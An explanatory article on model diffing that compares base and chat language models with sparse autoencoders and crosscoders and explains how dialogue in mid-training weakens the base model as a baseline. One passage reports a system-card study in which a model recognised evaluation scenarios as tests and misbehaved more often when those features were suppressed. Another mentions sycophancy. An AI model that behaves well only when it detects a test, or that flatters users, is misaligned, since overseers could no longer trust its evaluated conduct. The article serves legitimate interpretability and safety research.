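# Comparing base and chat models when the base model was already trained on dialogue

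## Base models, chat models and the comparison between them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build one in two broad steps. First they train the network on a very large body of text to produce a base model, which continues a document from its opening. Then they train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests, which produces a chat model, the kind of system most people know as an assistant.

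Researchers compare a base model with the chat model made from it to find out what chat training changed. Model diffing is the study of how two models differ internally, and a typical question is which concepts the chat model has that its base model lacks. This comparison relies on the base model to show what the model was like before it learned to act as an assistant. Many recent base models are poor baselines because their developers had already mixed conversations between users and assistants into the training text.

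### The order of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the network web pages, textbooks, academic papers, code and some machine-written text. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so that it assigns a higher probability to the actual next token in the text. This objective does not reward correct or helpful answers. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, describe how a base model given a multiple-choice question may continue with a wrong option and then explain the mistake, because textbooks contain passages like that.

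Many developers then add mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on a smaller and more selective mix of text. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, found no standard definition and wrote their own, which covers any phase between pretraining and post-training that mixes code, mathematics or instruction-formatted text into general text. Such a phase is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, also include extending how much text a model can take in at once. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), mid-training for recent coding models such as Qwen3-Coder-Next and GLM-5 included hundreds of billions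 of tokens of agentic data, meaning text in which a model works through a task step by step with tools.

Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, for which developers collect instructions paired with good responses. They format each pair using a chat template, a fixed format in which special tokens mark where the user's and assistant's turns begin. The model still learns to predict the next token, but only the response tokens count towards the training signal. In preference training, each example contains an instruction, a preferred response and a rejected one, and training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts, for instance by checking whether a sum is correct, and makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Not all developers follow this order, and some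 apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Developers save many checkpoints but publish few. Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open model, has no public base version. In contrast, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released every intermediate checkpoint of their models along with the data. Their larger model, with 32 billion weights, was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, then mid-trained on a mix of 100 billion tokens, then trained on another 100 billion that included many long documents. Only the checkpoint at the end of all three stages is called Olmo 3 Base. "Base" therefore refers to the checkpoint that one team handed over to another, which may already have had a good deal of specialised training.

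### Activations and the concepts in them

The weights stay fixed once training ends. What varies from one text to the next is the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes that text. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every token gets its own long list of numbers, and the list travels through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

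new list = old list + output of the layer

This running total is called the residual stream. Interpretability researchers got this picture largely from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model used in several base-versus-chat comparisons, the residual stream is a list of 2,304 numbers.

A single entry in a token's activation seldom means much on its own, so researchers treat a concept as a direction, a particular combination of entries that rise and fall together. The further the activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) lists this idea, the linear representation hypothesis, among the foundations of its method. It is still a hypothesis, but some experimental results match its predictions. In *Talking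 Heads*, a study of two language models, earlier layers wrote features into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them out.

Models seem to represent far more concepts than their activations have entries, so the concepts' directions overlap and each activation is a blend of them. Researchers call this superposition, and it makes the directions hard to find. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network meant to undo the blending. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of just a few of them. Each dictionary entry is called a latent and ideally stands for one concept.

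Suppose a model reads "The ferry passed under the Golden Gate Bridge". Its activation at the last word is a list of 2,304 numbers that a person can't interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder might rewrite that list, using invented figures, as eight parts "Golden Gate Bridge", three parts "boats and harbours" and one part "end of a proper name", with every other latent in the dictionary at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted interpretable features of this kind from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's chat models ("feature" is Anthropic's word for what a latent captures). One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek as well as in English. When the researchers turned up its strength, the model's replies began to dwell on the bridge, as Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes. This kind of intervention is better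 evidence than a plausible label because it shows that the feature affects what the model does.

In symbols, the autoencoder approximates an activation h as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

where each d is a direction from the dictionary, each f is the strength of that latent on this token (zero or positive, and mostly zero), and b is a constant offset. Training pulls two ways. One term of the loss punishes the squared distance between h and its approximation. The other punishes latents for being active, and so keeps the sum short. Neither term mentions concepts. Whether a latent stands for anything a person would recognise is something researchers check afterwards, by reading the passages that activate it most or by having a language model read them and propose a label.

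Researchers can use latents as the units for comparing a base model with a chat model. They can train a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary shared by both models, or they can train an ordinary sparse autoencoder and check which latents became more active in the chat model. Both methods produce a list of candidate concepts, which researchers then review by hand.

### What model diffing is for

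The idea comes from software, where a programmer reviewing a new version of a program looks only at the lines that changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the equivalent proposal for neural networks to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. The team hoped that safety reviewers could inspect what had changed since the last model instead of starting from scratch each time.

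Another reason to expect this to work for base and chat models is that post-training is short. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that because fine-tuning typically takes far less compute than pretraining, its effects should be limited in scope and therefore easier to understand than the whole model. Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model, for example, took about 47 days to train up to the base checkpoint and about nine days to post-train. Lindsey and colleagues also cite earlier work by Kissane and others in which sparse autoencoders trained on a base model mostly carried over to its fine-tuned versions, which suggests that much of what the base model represents internally survives fine-tuning.

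It is now less clear how far this argument applies. After the first release, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 processors. This extension alone used about 4,700 processor-days, more than a tenth of the roughly 40,700 used in the main pretraining phase. Compute is also only a proxy for how much a model changes internally. Minder and colleagues themselves say there is no conclusive evidence for the common view that fine-tuning mostly repurposes what a model already has.

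The other motive is safety. Some of the behaviours people worry about most can arise during post-training, including sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Ordinary tests find such a behaviour only if somebody thought to test for it. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend diffs for "unknown unknowns" because a diff can reveal behaviours nobody anticipated. They give the example of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which OpenAI's users found absurdly sycophantic. A diff against the previous version could hypothetically have flagged the change before release. This argument holds even if post-training is not the only source of such behaviours. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* notes in a footnote that base models reportedly show sycophancy too, and suggests that post-training probably changes how often it appears and what triggers it.

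The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on testing that model, uses the method to track evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model treats a scenario as a test. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a checkpoint from post-training, then measured which features became more active between an early post-training checkpoint and the final model. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, features for fake, suspicious or fictional content were among the ten whose activity increased most. On ordinary pretraining documents, almost no features changed in activity.

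The researchers then suppressed such features. On a set of 100 tempting scenarios, the unaltered model described the situation as a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. With some of these features suppressed, it mentioned tests less often and misbehaved in as many as 8 or 9% of cases. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength produced no misconduct. Some of the model's good conduct in these tests therefore seems to have depended on features that represent the scenario as fake. Anthropic could not fully exclude that the suppressed features also represented something about good and bad behaviour, which would weaken this interpretation. It repeated the comparison for Claude Opus 4.5, where features for narrative storytelling rose on several of the same tests, but said the significance of this was unclear.

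Both of Anthropic's comparisons were between two checkpoints within post-training. The earlier checkpoint had already been partly trained as an assistant, and the comparisons didn't depend on assuming otherwise.

### The assumption about the base model

Comparing a base model with a chat model requires a stronger assumption, that the base model represents the state before any assistant training and anything the chat model has in addition comes from post-training. Lindsey and colleagues accordingly interpret features specific to one of the two models as those that fine-tuning taught or erased. Chan and colleagues state the assumption explicitly. They describe mid-training as using unlabelled text, and write that the markers of a chat template are "not expected to have appeared anywhere" in a model's pretraining data.

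That was a fair description of older models. It fits newer ones less well because, since chatbots came into wide use, even plain web text contains a lot of their output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model for this reason, and notes that nobody can rule out that Llama or Mistral was trained on other models' writing. An experiment in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* hints at how such text affects a base model. The researchers replaced the layers of Gemma 2 2B's base version, step by step, with layers from its chat version. When asked who had trained them, early hybrids named ChatGPT and OpenAI. The researchers presume that the chat layers supplied "I am a chatbot" and that the base layers filled in the most familiar chatbot from their training data.

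Dialogue data in mid-training breaks the assumption that whatever the base and chat models share came from ordinary text. If the mid-training mix contains many exchanges between users and assistants, the network may well form the concept "a user has asked for something and an assistant must now reply" at that stage. Developers save the base checkpoint after mid-training, so it would already contain the concept, and the comparison would count it as shared. Errors of method aside, whatever appears only in the chat model did arrive after the base checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into Olmo 3's mid-training mix to lay the groundwork for post-training, so a comparison that starts from Olmo 3 Base starts from a model that already contains part of the assistant.

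## How a crosscoder comparison is made and read

A crosscoder comparison produces a list of latents that seem to belong only to the chat model. The list's length depends partly on what post-training added and partly on how researchers trained the crosscoder. With the original training method, most of the latents listed for Gemma 2 2B stood for something the base model also represented.

### Training on paired activations

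Researchers run the same text through both models and record each model's activations at the same layer, which gives two lists of numbers for every token. A reply to the post *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which reproduced the method on Gemma 2 2B, describes the crosscoder as essentially a sparse autoencoder trained on the two lists joined end to end.

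The encoder turns both activations into a single set of latent strengths. For latent j,

f_j = max(0, e_j,base · h_base + e_j,chat · h_chat + c_j)

Here h_base and h_chat are the two activations, e_j,base and e_j,chat are directions learned in training, and c_j is a constant. Each dot product measures how far an activation extends along its direction, and the maximum replaces a negative total with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the two activations separately. It uses the same strengths for both but has a different set of directions for each model:

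h_base ≈ f₁d₁,base + f₂d₂,base + … + b_base

h_chat ≈ f₁d₁,chat + f₂d₂,chat + … + b_chat

Suppose the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge has strength eight on some token. The decoder adds eight times the latent's base direction to the base model's reconstruction and eight times its chat direction to the chat model's. The two directions can differ in length, so the concept can be weaker in one model, but the ratio of their lengths is the same on every token.

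Training minimises the following loss, averaged over tokens:

loss = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

The double bars mean the length, or norm, of a list of numbers, and ĥ is a reconstruction. The loss balances reconstruction against sparsity, as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Its last term, an L1 penalty, grows with the total size of the latents' contributions, and the constant λ sets the penalty's weight.

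The penalty uses the sum of the two directions' lengths rather than the length of the two joined into one vector. This makes a large difference to latents that are weak in one model. Suppose a latent's chat direction has length 1 and its base direction has length 0.1. Shrinking the base direction to zero lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1, but lowers the joined length only from √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, to 1. Removing the weak direction therefore reduces the penalty about twenty times as much under the sum. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced the crosscoder, used the sum in all their experiments and thought the joined version might be better only where model-specific features don't matter. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up from the same team, say that the joined version does not produce exclusive features.

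### Reading the decoder norms

If a latent helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction serves no purpose and training shrinks it towards zero. Researchers can therefore compare the lengths of a latent's two directions to see which model it belongs to. The relative norm difference puts this comparison on a scale from 0 to 1:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

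The score is 0.5 when the two norms are equal, 1 when the base norm is zero, and 0 when the chat norm is zero. Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if it scores between 0 and 0.1, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only between 0.9 and 1. Latents between these ranges get no label. These ranges mean that a chat-only latent's base direction can be up to a fifth as long as its chat direction, and that a shared latent's shorter direction is at least four fifths as long as the other.

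Some papers use a different scale, on which a latent's score is one model's norm divided by the sum of both. Jiralerspong and Bricken use it, as does *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a crosscoder study of models trained to imitate other models. A latent with a chat norm of 5 and a base norm of 1 scores 0.9 on the first scale and 0.83 on the second, so cut-offs on the two scales aren't directly comparable.

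### The first results

In October 2024 Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' relative norms fell into three obvious groups. Between four and five thousand latents were specific to the base model, a similar number were specific to the chat model, and the rest were shared. The researchers presented the work as preliminary and could not readily interpret most of the model-specific latents.

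Some of the interpretable base-specific latents represent kinds of exchanges between a human and an assistant that Claude is trained not to have. One is active on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. Claude 3 Sonnet's base model evidently had concepts for talking to an assistant before post-training. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* suggests that fine-tuning may need to delete such outdated concepts and replace them. The paper's crosscoder, with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B, also produced three groups, with about 225 latents specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base. The base-specific latents were often hard to understand at a glance.

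Mishra-Sharma and colleagues investigated why exclusive latents are so hard to interpret. In their comparisons, these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to contexts with nothing obvious in common. The researchers attribute this to the dictionary's limited capacity. A shared latent reduces the error in both models and incurs the penalty in both, so when the reduction outweighs the penalty, the net benefit is twice that of an exclusive latent. An exclusive latent therefore has to account for a lot of activity to be included in the dictionary, and it does so by combining several concepts.

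They tested this on synthetic activations whose true concepts they knew. With 700 concepts and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents were active more often than the shared ones. With 450 concepts and 4,096 latents, the difference disappeared. To fix this in real models, they forced 10,000 of about 250,000 latents to have identical directions in both models and penalised them only a tenth to a fifth as much as the others. After that, most exclusive latents in a small Claude-like model had a single meaning, related to tool use or chatbot behaviour.

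This makes the exclusive latents easier to read, but a readable latent can still represent a concept that the base model also has. Minder and colleagues found two ways the L1 penalty causes this.

### Complete shrinkage

In ordinary sparse autoencoders, the L1 penalty makes latents activate too weakly. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) call this systematic underestimate "shrinkage" in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. In a crosscoder, the same penalty can remove a concept from one model's side entirely.

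As an invented example, suppose that on certain tokens a concept accounts for 5 units of the chat model's activation and 2 units of the base model's, and that λ is 6. In the loss above, each unit the latent contributes adds 6, and each gap it leaves adds the square of the gap.

For the chat model, the best contribution is 2 units, which leaves a gap of 3 and gives a total of 9 + 12 = 21. Contributing nothing would give 25, and contributing all 5 units would give 30. For the base model, the best contribution is zero, because contributing nothing gives 4 and contributing even one unit gives 1 + 6 = 7. In general, the penalty reduces each model's contribution by λ/2 units, here 3, and a concept with less than that in one model disappears from that model's side.

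The true strengths, 5 in the chat model and 2 in the base model, give a relative norm difference of 0.8, which is outside the chat-only band. The crosscoder's directions have lengths in the ratio 2 to 0, which gives a difference of 1, inside the band. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The base model's 2 units are still present in the part of its activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct.

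This error could matter a great deal for a base model that was trained on a modest amount of dialogue. If that data left the model with a weak version of a concept that post-training then strengthened, the concept might well appear entirely new in an L1 crosscoder.

### Latent decoupling

Latent decoupling can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose it has strength 1 in each. If the crosscoder uses a single shared latent with two directions of length 1, the penalty is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. If it instead uses two latents, one that contributes only to the base reconstruction and one that contributes only to the chat reconstruction, each has a penalty of 1, so the total is again 2. The reconstructions are also identical, so the loss is the same in both cases. But the two separate latents make it look as though each model has a concept the other lacks.

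The pair has an advantage when the two models use the concept on somewhat different tokens. Suppose the concept is present in both models on 100 tokens, in the chat model alone on another 20, and in the base model alone on a further 20. An accurate description needs three latents: a shared one for the 100 tokens and an exclusive one for each group of 20. Its total penalty is 200 + 20 + 20 = 240. The crosscoder can also use two latents, one for the 120 tokens where the concept is present in the chat model and one for the 120 where it is present in the base model. This has the same total penalty and uses one fewer latent in the dictionary. However, the concept is exclusive to the chat model on only 20 of the resulting chat-only latent's 120 tokens.

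Minder and colleagues looked for such pairs in an L1 crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B. They found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent's chat direction was nearly parallel to a base-only latent's base direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were strongly active mainly in different contexts. In other pairs, the contexts overlapped substantially, as decoupling would predict.

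### Latent scaling

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues test whether a supposedly chat-only latent helps explain the base model's activations. Their method, latent scaling, adapts an idea from *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, which gave each latent of a trained autoencoder an adjustable multiplier to correct for shrinkage. In latent scaling, the multiplier β measures how much of a latent's chat direction is present in the base model.

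For a given latent, let f_i be its strength on token i, d its chat direction scaled to length 1, and h_i the base model's activation. The best β is the one that minimises

Σ ‖β f_i d − h_i‖²

Multiplying out the term for one token gives β²f_i² − 2βf_i(h_i · d) + ‖h_i‖². The last part doesn't depend on β. Setting the derivative of the rest to zero gives

β_base = Σ f_i (h_i · d) / Σ f_i²

If the latent is either on or off, and the concept has strength α wherever it is present in the base model, then β equals α times the share of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present in that model. A β of 0.5 could therefore mean that the concept is present at half strength on all of those tokens or at full strength on half of them.

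A concept that is new to the chat model should have a β_base near zero. In practice it may be somewhat higher because directions overlap. The researchers therefore compute β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations and use the ratio

ν = β_base / β_chat

A value near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a value near 1 means it is equally present in both.

This ratio shows that something is wrong but not which error caused it. To identify the error, the researchers repeat the calculation on two parts of the activation. For the error ratio, they look for the concept in what remains after removing the other latents' contributions. For the reconstruction ratio, they look for it in the crosscoder's reconstruction. A latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

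In the shrinkage example, the part left over contains 2 units of the concept in the base model and 5 in the chat model, so the error ratio is 0.4 and the latent fails. Its reconstruction ratio is 0 because the concept is missing from the base reconstruction. In the decoupling example, the error ratio is 0 because the base-only twin has already accounted for the concept. But the base reconstruction contains the concept on 100 of the latent's 120 active tokens, so the reconstruction ratio is 0.83 and this latent also fails.

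### The Gemma 2 2B experiment

Minder and colleagues used web text and chat logs to train two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the middle of its 26 layers. Each had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active on a typical token. One used the L1 penalty, and the other used BatchTopK, a method from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that limits how many latents are active without penalising their size.

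With an average limit of 100 latents per token and a batch of 1,000 tokens, BatchTopK keeps the 100,000 largest latent contributions in the batch and sets the rest to zero. A complicated token can therefore have more than 100 active latents, and a simple one fewer. In the crosscoder version, a latent's contribution is its strength times the sum of its two norms.

This should prevent both errors. The loss no longer rewards shorter directions, so training no longer pushes the crosscoder to erase the 2 units in the shrinkage example. In the decoupling example, the accurate description with three latents needs 140 activations, one on each token. The misleading description with two latents needs 240, because both are active on the 100 tokens where the concept is present in both models. If the dictionary has room for the extra latent, the accurate description uses less of the limit.

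The L1 crosscoder yielded 3,176 chat-only latents and 1,437 base-only ones, while the BatchTopK crosscoder yielded 134 chat-only and 5 base-only. Most of the chat-only latents failed the test in the L1 crosscoder and passed it in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The researchers then repeated the comparison on other pairs of models, including two in which the first model was already a chat or reasoning model and the second was a version specialised by further training. The table gives the number of latents in the 0.9 to 1 band and the share of them with a ratio above 0.6. The 0.6 threshold is more lenient than the cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5, so it catches only the clearest failures.

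| Models compared | L1: latents in the band | L1: clear failures | BatchTopK: latents in the band | BatchTopK: clear failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after extended reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

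In every row, the L1 penalty makes the later model look more novel than it is. In the last two rows, nearly everything the L1 crosscoder marked as new was already in the earlier model. These earlier models had already been post-trained, which may be why BatchTopK put nothing in the band. The later training was also narrower than ordinary chat training, which could explain the same result, and the figures don't separate the two explanations.

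Dialogue in the base model's training data should shorten the list of chat-only latents from an L1 crosscoder, while shrinkage and decoupling lengthen it. The list's length doesn't show how much each contributed, so a long list is poor evidence that the base model lacked the concepts of an assistant.

The errors also make latents harder to interpret. Minder and colleagues had a language model describe latents, then tested whether the descriptions could be used to identify new passages that activated them. The L1 latents most affected by the two errors did markedly worse on this test, while those hardly affected did about as well as the BatchTopK latents. Some of the obscure latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet comparison may therefore have been errors of this kind, although crowding in the dictionary would also produce obscure latents.

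### What BatchTopK can miss

Later studies, including *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* and *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), have adopted BatchTopK for these reasons. But a short list from a BatchTopK crosscoder doesn't cover everything that changed.

The chat-only band is narrow and leaves out many latents that pass a strict ratio test. For Gemma 2 2B, 301 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 in the L1 crosscoder. The band holds only 134 latents, so at least 167 of the 301 lie outside it. With BatchTopK, the relative norm difference correlates well with both ratios, so it is reasonable to rank latents by it, but 0.9 is not a natural boundary.

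BatchTopK also retains the preference for shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. BatchTopK favors the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2, even though the exclusive one matters more to its own model. When they removed this preference by choosing the active latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of chat-only latents that passed the test did not increase.

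Jiralerspong and Bricken dealt with the problem by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. On synthetic data, where they knew which concepts were exclusive to one model, their version recovered more of these concepts than a standard crosscoder but generally also produced more false alarms. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false alarm. Someone who wants to know how much post-training added might prefer fewer false alarms, even if that means missing more differences.

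Kassem and colleagues found that ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders also fail on narrow fine-tuning, such as training a model to hold one false belief. Such a change affects few tokens and barely alters the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder uses its latents for common concepts that both models share. Their version reserves 80% of the dictionary for latents that are not shared and adds a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* suggests that a sparse autoencoder trained directly on that difference may be a better default than a crosscoder.

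### The concepts on the list

The 134 chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder are mostly about what a user wants and how an assistant should respond. Minder and colleagues read passages that activated a latent at several strengths, guessed what it stood for, and tested the guess on prompts they wrote.

Several latents relate to refusal. One is active on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, and another on a remark disparaging French people, but neither is active on the other's example. A third is active after the model has refused. Other latents detect false statements by the user, requests that lack necessary information, jokes, and requests to summarise or rewrite a text. Two respond to how long or detailed an answer the user wants.

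Some chat-only latents are specific enough to distinguish between similar prompts. A latent for the limits of the model's knowledge is strongly active on "What is the current Gold price?" and inactive on "What determines the current Gold price?". A latent for personal questions reaches an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and only 16 on "When are people scared?". Many chat-only latents are active mainly on the special tokens of the chat template.

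The researchers also strengthened two of the refusal latents while the model read a harmless question about how to make cheese. With the harmful-instructions latent, the model began by saying it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. With the stereotypes latent, it began by warning against harmful stereotypes. Both times, it then answered the question. The latents evidently influence how the model responds, and each produces the kind of refusal its label describes.

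Even among these latents, some are partly present in the base model. The latent that is active after a refusal is about the closest to absent on the list, with a reconstruction ratio of 0.06. The personal-questions latent has a ratio of 0.43, just under the cut-off of 0.5, and one of the false-statement latents has a ratio of 0.33. The ratio is more informative than the label "chat-specific", which covers this whole range.

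### New concepts and new uses of old ones

Passing the test doesn't prove that post-training created a concept. Minder and colleagues call it a significant limitation that they cannot distinguish a new latent from an existing one that merely activates on different inputs after post-training.

The decoupling example shows why. Even the accurate description with three latents contains a chat-only latent, for the 20 tokens where the concept is present only in the chat model. Latent scaling uses only the tokens on which a latent is active. The concept is absent from the base model on those 20 tokens, so both ratios are zero and the latent passes. Yet the same concept is present in the base model, in the same direction, on 120 other tokens. The crosscoder can only record this difference with separate latents, because each latent has a single strength for both models and a fixed proportion between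 them.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic activations. They gave two simulated models the same concepts and varied how often each concept was active in both at once. Concepts that were rarely active in both models at once appeared in the crosscoder as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model. The researchers think this may partly explain why they kept finding nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents when they compared real base and chat models.

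In the Claude 3 Sonnet comparison, nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, but a few thousand had very low or even negative alignment. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the chat model was using concepts from the base model in a new way, though they did not investigate further. A search for chat-only latents would miss these cases because their norms are similar in both models.

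A chat-only latent for refusal could mean that post-training gave the model a representation of refusal. It could equally mean that the base model already had one, perhaps from dialogues in its training data, and that the chat model applies it to requests the base model would have answered.

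## How dialogue in the base model changes the result

Suppose a base model learned to represent refusal from dialogues in its mid-training data, and post-training only made the model use that representation more. Whether comparing the base and chat models is then misleading depends on the question the comparison is meant to answer.

The released base model is the right reference for measuring what post-training added to it, whatever data its developers used, and a concept it already had should count as shared. But comparing the chat model with the released base understates what all the training on dialogue added, in mid-training and post-training together. It also understates what the chat model has that a model trained only on web text would lack. In both cases, whatever the base model learned in mid-training is present in both models, so the comparison doesn't show it as a difference.

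The effect of training on dialogue is a separate question from the effect of training on anything beyond web text. Mid-training also adds mathematics, code and worked reasoning, which may be new relative to web text but aren't dialogue, and web text already contains plenty of dialogue, from forum threads to chatbot output. To isolate the effect of dialogue, researchers would need a second model trained in the same way but without the dialogue. Comparing against a checkpoint from before mid-training comes close to answering the question about web text. The difference between the two questions is probably growing, since *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes a growing number of mainstream models that include instruction data in that phase.

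### A worked example

Take a concept such as "the user wants a short answer", with invented strengths. A checkpoint saved before mid-training has it at 0.05. The released base model, after a mid-training phase that included dialogue, has it at 0.60, and the chat model has it at 1.00. When the chat model's strength is 1 and the reference checkpoint's is some smaller number s, the relative norm difference simplifies to

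Δ = 1 − s/2

The table adds a base model whose developers used much more dialogue, so that it has the concept at 0.95.

| Reference checkpoint | Strength in the reference | Δ | Label | Rise from there to the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 0.05 | 0.975 | chat-only | 0.95 |
| Released base | 0.60 | 0.70 | none | 0.40 |
| Base with much more dialogue | 0.95 | 0.525 | shared | 0.05 |

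The chat model has the concept at the same strength in every row. With the released base, 0.55 of the total 0.95 rise occurs during mid-training and 0.40, or about 42%, during post-training. A researcher who reads only the chat-only list will miss the post-training increase.

A little dialogue is enough to cause this. A concept drops off the chat-only list once mid-training lifts it past a fifth of its final strength, even if post-training supplies nearly all the rest. A researcher who ranks every latent by its score is more likely to notice the concept, because 0.70 is still well above the scores of most shared latents.

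The arithmetic assumes that the length of a direction equals the strength of the concept, that the concept is active on the same tokens in every checkpoint, and that the crosscoder gives it a single latent and measures it without error. It also assumes that the models' activations have the same overall size. That last assumption fails in Gemma 2 2B, where Minder and colleagues found larger activations in the chat model, which pushes all the scores up somewhat. The 0.55 reflects all of mid-training, so text other than dialogue could have caused part of it.

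This kind of partial strengthening occurs in real models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Ten early heads that carry an opinion stated in the prompt had an average effect of 0.116 in the chat model and 0.051 in the base. Ten later heads that retrieve the answer had almost the same effect in both (0.118 and 0.117). Post-training seems to have amplified a mechanism for carrying the opinion that the base model already had. The early heads would score 0.78 on the scale above, but this conversion is rough because a head's effect is a different quantity from the length of a decoder direction.

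### When an error points to a real change

An L1 crosscoder might still flag the concept at 0.60, but for the wrong reason. This is an inference from its loss function, not a measured result.

If shrinkage takes 0.7 off each model's contribution, the chat model's falls from 1.00 to 0.30 and the base model's from 0.60 to zero. Δ is then 1, and the concept goes on the chat-only list. A reduction of 0.5 would also be enough, since it leaves 0.50 and 0.10, for a Δ of exactly 0.9.

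The label is false because the base model has the concept, but the latent does mark a concept that post-training made two thirds stronger. Using latent scaling, the researcher would find the concept in the base model at 60% of its strength in the chat model. That is far above the cut-off of 0.2 for the error ratio, so the researcher would discard the latent as an artifact. A BatchTopK crosscoder would probably never list it.

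Both corrections correctly identify whether a concept is new, but they can hide that an existing one became stronger. When BatchTopK shortens the chat-only list for Gemma 2 2B, some of the latents it removes may represent concepts that post-training strengthened considerably. Training the base model on dialogue should make such cases more common, because it leaves more of an assistant's concepts at intermediate strength before post-training. The ratio is therefore worth keeping even for latents that fail the chat-only test.

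### The Qwen2.5 exception

The most direct evidence on the effect of dialogue in the base model's training data comes from *Feature Drift*, which uses a simpler method than a crosscoder. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on six base models, then used them to reconstruct the activations of the corresponding chat models. If a chat model represents things that its base doesn't, an autoencoder trained only on the base should reconstruct the chat model's activations less accurately.

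The six were two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The researchers trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents at each of three depths, on two billion tokens of SlimPajama, a general pretraining corpus. They scored each dictionary by the share of variance in the activations that it left unexplained. Switching from SlimPajama to chat logs, still on the base model, raised that share by about 5%. Then switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%, for a total increase of 7 to 8%.

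Most of the loss therefore came from the text, not from post-training. Qwen2.5 was the exception and showed very little loss in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's base models being trained on a substantial amount of conversation data, which would leave a smaller gap between the base and chat models.

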